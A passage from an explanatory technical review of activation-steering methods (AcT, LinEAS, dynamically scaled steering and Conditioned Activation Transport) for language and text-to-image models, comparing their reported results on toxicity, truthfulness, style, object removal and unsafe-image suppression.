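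Guo and Du's method handles these cases without fitting anything in advance. It feeds the negative prompt into the attention layers and flips the sign of the values the prompt contributes, so the more a part of the picture resembles the unwanted object, the more strongly the method cancels it. On 200 difficult prompt pairs, it scored 0.420 for avoiding the unwanted element at a setting that favours picture quality and 0.545 at a stronger one, while earlier methods for few-step models scored 0.320 to 0.380. Guo and Du's method came out after AcT, and both work on FLUX.1-schnell, so they would be easy to compare.

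The AcT paper doesn't compare AcT numerically with negative prompts of any kind. It does run AcT on the same prompts for which negative prompts failed, but the cake comparison uses AcT on SDXL and a negative prompt on Stable Diffusion 3, so both the model and the method differ. The researchers also didn't compare AcT with methods that retrain a model to erase a concept, and they didn't test unsafe content, which a later method, Conditioned Activation Transport, targets. The pink-elephant problem could do real harm with unsafe content because, as Hwang and colleagues point out, a prompt can look acceptable because it forbids something and still lead the model to draw it.

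### Adding an object

In principle, swapping the source and target prompts turns removal into addition. In a web article, Apple gives the example of going from prompts without people to prompts with people, and suggests that AcT could control the number of trees in a picture. These are illustrations; the paper measures adding styles and removing animals, but not adding objects.

Success at removing an object doesn't guarantee success at adding one. To remove a gorilla, the model only has to draw the scene it would have drawn anyway, but adding one also requires placing the animal and drawing it at a sensible size. AcT doesn't control either placement or size, because each map treats every position alike. In Apple's summary of LinEAS, the team's later method, Rodriguez and colleagues report that it outperforms existing steering methods at both removing and adding concepts in single-step image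 models.

The AcT paper warns in its ethics statement that the method could "theoretically" suppress or introduce any concept, and so lead to tools for censorship or misinformation. Three animals, one of which often remained in FLUX's pictures, are thin evidence that it works on any concept. The concern is still reasonable, because AcT leaves the prompt unchanged and adds almost nothing to the running time. A company could use it to keep a subject out of the pictures of its users, who would have no obvious way to tell.

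## Whether the same method works for text, images and newer image models

The same Activation Transport procedure works for text and images, but its maps can't be moved between models because each one is fitted to one activation in one model. A map fitted on the language model Gemma2-2B can't be used in SDXL, and SDXL's watercolor maps can't be used in FLUX. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore fitted new maps for each model and concept, using the same procedure and the same default strength of λ = 1.

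The researchers also kept the same rules for averaging (over tokens for text, positions for images) and for restricting the maps' range, but they had to choose the layers for each model, as with SDXL and FLUX. They report language results for each method's best layer type, which varied. For reducing toxic text, Mean-AcT did best on normalization layers in Gemma2-2B and on attention layers in the larger Llama3-8B.

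### Results on language models

To test toxicity, the researchers gave each language model 1,000 prompts known to provoke toxic text and used a classifier to check whether the continuations were toxic. They tested truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. The MC1 score below is the share of questions on which the model assigns a higher probability to the one correct answer than to any of the false ones.

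| Test | Unsteered | ITI-c | Mean-AcT | Linear-AcT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic text, Gemma2-2B | 4.17% | 0.74% | 0.54% | 0.56% |
| Toxic text, Llama3-8B | 5.80% | 1.60% | 1.38% | 1.35% |
| Correct answers, Gemma2-2B | 21.05% | 24.53% | 25.07% | 26.00% |
| Correct answers, Llama3-8B | 25.46% | 30.11% | 32.88% | 33.22% |

Linear-AcT cut toxicity 7.5-fold on Gemma2-2B and 4.3-fold on Llama3-8B, compared with 7.7-fold and 4.2-fold for Mean-AcT. The differences between the two methods are much smaller than the variation between runs, so rescaling the activations, which only Linear-AcT does, had no visible effect on toxicity. It may have helped slightly with truthfulness.

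Linear-AcT and Mean-AcT differed more when the researchers used them to make Gemma2-2B write about a chosen concept. For each of seven concepts, they fitted maps from 700 sentences about other things to 700 sentences containing the concept. Linear-AcT worked best at a strength (λ) of about 1, where a second language model found the concept in 87% of the generated sentences (the median over the seven concepts). Mean-AcT peaked at about 2.5, and ITI-c needed about 5 to match Linear-AcT. On images, both versions of AcT peaked at 1 when adding a style. The evidence for using the same default strength on text and images is therefore stronger for Linear-AcT than for Mean-AcT.

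The size of the toxicity reduction also depends on how the researchers fit the maps. In the LinEAS paper, Rodríguez and colleagues fitted Linear-AcT with only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. Toxicity on Gemma2-2B fell from 4.00% to 1.60%, a 2.5-fold reduction, but ITI-c reduced it further, to 1.17%. Linear-AcT beat ITI-c on the other three models they tested. They also used different layers of Gemma2-2B, so the small sample may not fully explain the result.

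### How far "modality-agnostic" goes

Rodríguez and colleagues call AcT "modality-agnostic" and believe it was the first steering method of this kind to work on both language and diffusion models. The word is a fair description of the fitting procedure, because the arithmetic is the same whether the numbers came from a sentence or a picture. But ActAdd and AurA didn't carry over to images, so portability isn't automatic.

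But optimal transport may not be why the method works on both text and images. ITI-c, which uses no transport map, also worked on images once the researchers had adapted it. Results from two media are also limited evidence for a general claim. The scores measure different things, so a 7.5-fold drop in toxic text and a rise from 12% to 95% in detected style can't show that AcT works equally well on both.

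The researchers ran the steered language models on ordinary material that needed no steering, to check for damage, but did no such check in the image experiments. With the toxicity maps on, Gemma2-2B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 53.1% to 51.3%.

### LinEAS, which fits all the maps together

In LinEAS, the same team replaced layer-by-layer fitting with end-to-end learning. Maiorca's doctoral thesis, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), lists it as a NeurIPS 2025 paper titled *LinEAS: End-to-End Learning of Activation Steering with a Distributional Loss*. Cuturi is again a co-author, and Maiorca joined the seven Apple researchers who wrote the earlier preprint.

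LinEAS keeps the form of Linear-AcT's maps, with one slope and one offset per activation, but finds the numbers differently. It starts by measuring how far the steered source values are from the target values. For one activation, it sorts both lists and computes

Δ = (1/n) Σ(uᵢ − vᵢ)²

where uᵢ and vᵢ are the i-th smallest values in the steered source list and the target list, and n is the number of values in each. In the earlier example, with source values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and target values of 2, 5, 7, 10, Δ is 15.5 without steering. The mean shift reduces it to 3.25, and Linear-AcT to 0.05.

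Linear-AcT finds the line with the lowest Δ for each activation in its own layer. LinEAS instead adds up Δ over every activation in every steered layer and adjusts all the slopes and offsets together to lower the total. This requires backpropagation, which traces how a change to an early map alters the later layers. The fit in an early layer can then be slightly worse if that improves the fit in later ones. An optional penalty pushes slopes towards 1 and offsets towards 0, so that many activations stay unchanged. On the language model Qwen-7B, the researchers kept the same reduction in toxicity while steering only about 1% of the activations.

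For the image comparison in the preprint, Rodríguez and colleagues ran the model DMD2 in a single step. They fitted LinEAS and Linear-AcT to five styles, with 32 source and 32 target samples each. LinEAS scored 0.30 and Linear-AcT 0.29 for similarity between the pictures and the style text. The pictures from both methods stayed about equally close to the unsteered ones.

People saw a larger difference than the CLIP scores did. The researchers showed ten participants pictures for 20 prompts in the five styles, which gave 1,000 judgments. Participants chose the picture that best blended prompt and style while staying faithful to the unsteered version. They picked LinEAS 63.3% of the time, Linear-AcT 24.4% and ITI-c 12.4%. This supports the earlier claim that Linear-AcT's pictures look better than ITI-c's, though the same team ran the study. It also suggests that CLIP scores miss much of what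 viewers care about, since a gap of 0.01 went with a preference of more than two to one. Because the single question combined style, content and faithfulness, the results can't show which of them determined participants' choices.

LinEAS may also suit users who want two effects at once, but the researchers measured this only on text. They fitted separate maps for day, night, elephant, football and fishing, then applied two maps in a row while Gemma2-2B continued "Once upon a time". A single Linear-AcT map produced its concept with an average probability of 0.82. With two Linear-AcT maps, both concepts appeared with a probability of 0.013, compared with 0.19 for LinEAS. The choice of concepts can't explain this gap between the methods, although some pairs, such as day and night, are awkward to combine in any story. Part of the problem may be that slopes multiply, so two maps with a slope of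 2.6 have a combined slope of 6.76, which spreads the values much more widely than either map was meant to.

### Steering prompts that don't need it

AcT and LinEAS treat every prompt as if it came from the source set. This suits a style slider, because the user has asked for every picture to change, but it is a poor fit for a safety feature, which would apply the maps to every prompt even though most would be harmless.

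Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, tested this problem on DMD2. Two of them, Suau and Rodríguez, also co-wrote the AcT paper. They tried to blur pictures of one subject, such as bananas, while leaving other pictures sharp. The blurring stood in for suppressing unsafe content, which they didn't want to print. They shifted activations by the difference in means, a method close to Mean-AcT, and repeated the test with six subjects.

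The shift blurred every picture, with or without a banana. The researchers then added a gate, a classifier in each layer that estimates how much an activation resembles those from the banana prompts. The model mixes the original and shifted values in proportion to that estimate, much as AcT does with λ. With the gate, the blurring was mostly limited to pictures with bananas. It usually covered the whole picture, even though the gate works position by position and could in principle have blurred only the banana. For each of the six subjects, the test used 16 prompts with the subject and 16 without it. The test didn't include Linear-AcT.

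### Conditioned Activation Transport

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), a team with no Apple authors, tested Linear-AcT on two newer image models in *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering*. They tried to remove unsafe content and found that linear steering often spoiled pictures for harmless prompts. One model, Z-Image, is a diffusion transformer that processes text and image information in one stream. The other, Infinity, builds a picture by predicting pieces of it in sequence, much as a language model predicts words, rather than by diffusion.

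They first had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a dataset of 2,300 prompt pairs. Each pair describes a safe and an unsafe version of nearly the same scene, such as a kitchen hydroponic system growing lettuce and a hidden one growing marijuana. The pairs cover 23 kinds of content, including nudity, hate symbols and torture. Matching the scenes closely keeps the maps from picking up unrelated differences, such as the time of day.

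Their method, Conditioned Activation Transport (CAT), changes an activation vector z as follows:

z′ = z + α · C(z̄) · (T(z̄) − z̄)

Here z̄ is the average of the vector over all positions, α is the strength, and C is 1 when z̄ looks unsafe and 0 otherwise. The map T is a small neural network that takes all the activations in a layer together as input, so it can learn combinations that Linear-AcT can't, because Linear-AcT fits a separate line to each activation. T is trained to map each unsafe vector to the vector of its safe counterpart, and training can also penalize moving vectors that are already safe.

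The researchers tried several conditions. One is a box based on AcT's range restriction. AcT checks each activation separately, but the box is stricter and switches off the whole map if any activation falls outside its range. Another condition draws an ellipsoid around the unsafe examples to account for how the activations vary together.

They measured safety by having an automatic classifier, ShieldGemma-2, judge pictures made from unsafe prompts. For quality, they used CLIP similarity on harmless COCO captions, with the steering still in place. These are some of their results:

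| Model and method | Condition | Strength | Unsafe pictures | Similarity on harmless captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image, unsteered | – | – | 33.91% | 0.35 |
| Z-Image, mean shift | Box | 1 | 9.57% | 0.34 |
| Z-Image, Linear-AcT | None | 0.5 | 1.74% | 0.08 |
| Z-Image, Linear-AcT | Box | 0.25 | 2.61% | 0.22 |
| Z-Image, CAT | None | 1 | 6.96% | 0.33 |
| Infinity, unsteered | – | – | 31.74% | 0.33 |
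| Infinity, mean shift | None | 0.5 | 12.17% | 0.32 |
| Infinity, Linear-AcT | None | 0.5 | 0.00% | 0.07 |
| Infinity, Linear-AcT | Ellipsoid | 0.25 | 2.61% | 0.16 |
| Infinity, CAT | Box | 0.5 or 1 | 4.78% | 0.32 |

(Two of the paper's tables disagree about CAT's strength on Infinity.)

Linear-AcT destroyed the images, which is the only reason it looks safest. This is serious evidence against treating AcT as a dependable default, because the damage appeared at half strength and, even with a condition, at quarter strength.

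The mean shift is also linear, but it hardly lowered the similarity score, so the problem isn't linear steering in general. The mean shift also came close to CAT on Z-Image. The percentages fit a test set of 230 prompts, which implies that the mean shift left 22 unsafe pictures and CAT left 16. CAT's advantage is clearer on Infinity, where the mean shift left 28 and CAT left 11.

This reverses the AcT researchers' argument that a slope keeps activations within familiar ranges better than a plain shift. The formula for the maps suggests why ω might do the opposite on harmless prompts. The distance that Linear-AcT moves a value is

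T(a) − a = (m_b − m_a) + (ω − 1)(a − m_a)

The first part is the mean shift, which is the same for every value. The second part grows with the distance between a and the source mean, m_a. A harmless prompt may produce values far from the average of the unsafe prompts, and a steep map would then move those values the furthest. Chrabąszcz and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues also may not have fitted Linear-AcT as Apple does. In their test on invented two-dimensional data, the unsafe points form a horizontal oval and the safe points a vertical one with the same centre. They say that Linear-AcT fails here because it can't rotate the oval, and collapses it into a thin strip. But the oval can be reshaped without rotation. If the horizontal oval is three times as wide as it is tall, and the vertical one the reverse, slopes of 1/3 across and 3 upwards turn one into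 the other. A correctly fitted Linear-AcT should find roughly those slopes. Fitting the lines to unsorted pairs could produce the collapse, because values that are barely correlated give slopes near zero. If the image experiments used the same fit, they are weaker evidence about Apple's method than the table suggests.

In CAT, the penalty for moving safe vectors seems to matter more than the condition in the method's name. The best version on Z-Image has no condition, and the best on Infinity uses the box adapted from AcT. The ellipsoid did not help on Z-Image, where every method combined with it left 34.78% of the pictures unsafe, slightly more than with no steering. On Infinity with the box, adding the penalty cut the unsafe pictures from 22.61% to 4.78% and raised the similarity score from 0.27 to 0.32.

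The results also depend on which part of the model the maps change. In SDXL and FLUX, Apple's maps act only on the denoiser. Chrabąszcz and colleagues steered the second half of both the text and image components, because steering early layers ruined the pictures. Limiting CAT to the image component of Z-Image had no benefit, with 35.65% of the pictures unsafe. Steering only the text component left 2.17% unsafe, compared with 6.96% for steering both, and the similarity score was almost the same. On Infinity, steering either component alone was not enough, but steering both lowered the rate to 4.78%.
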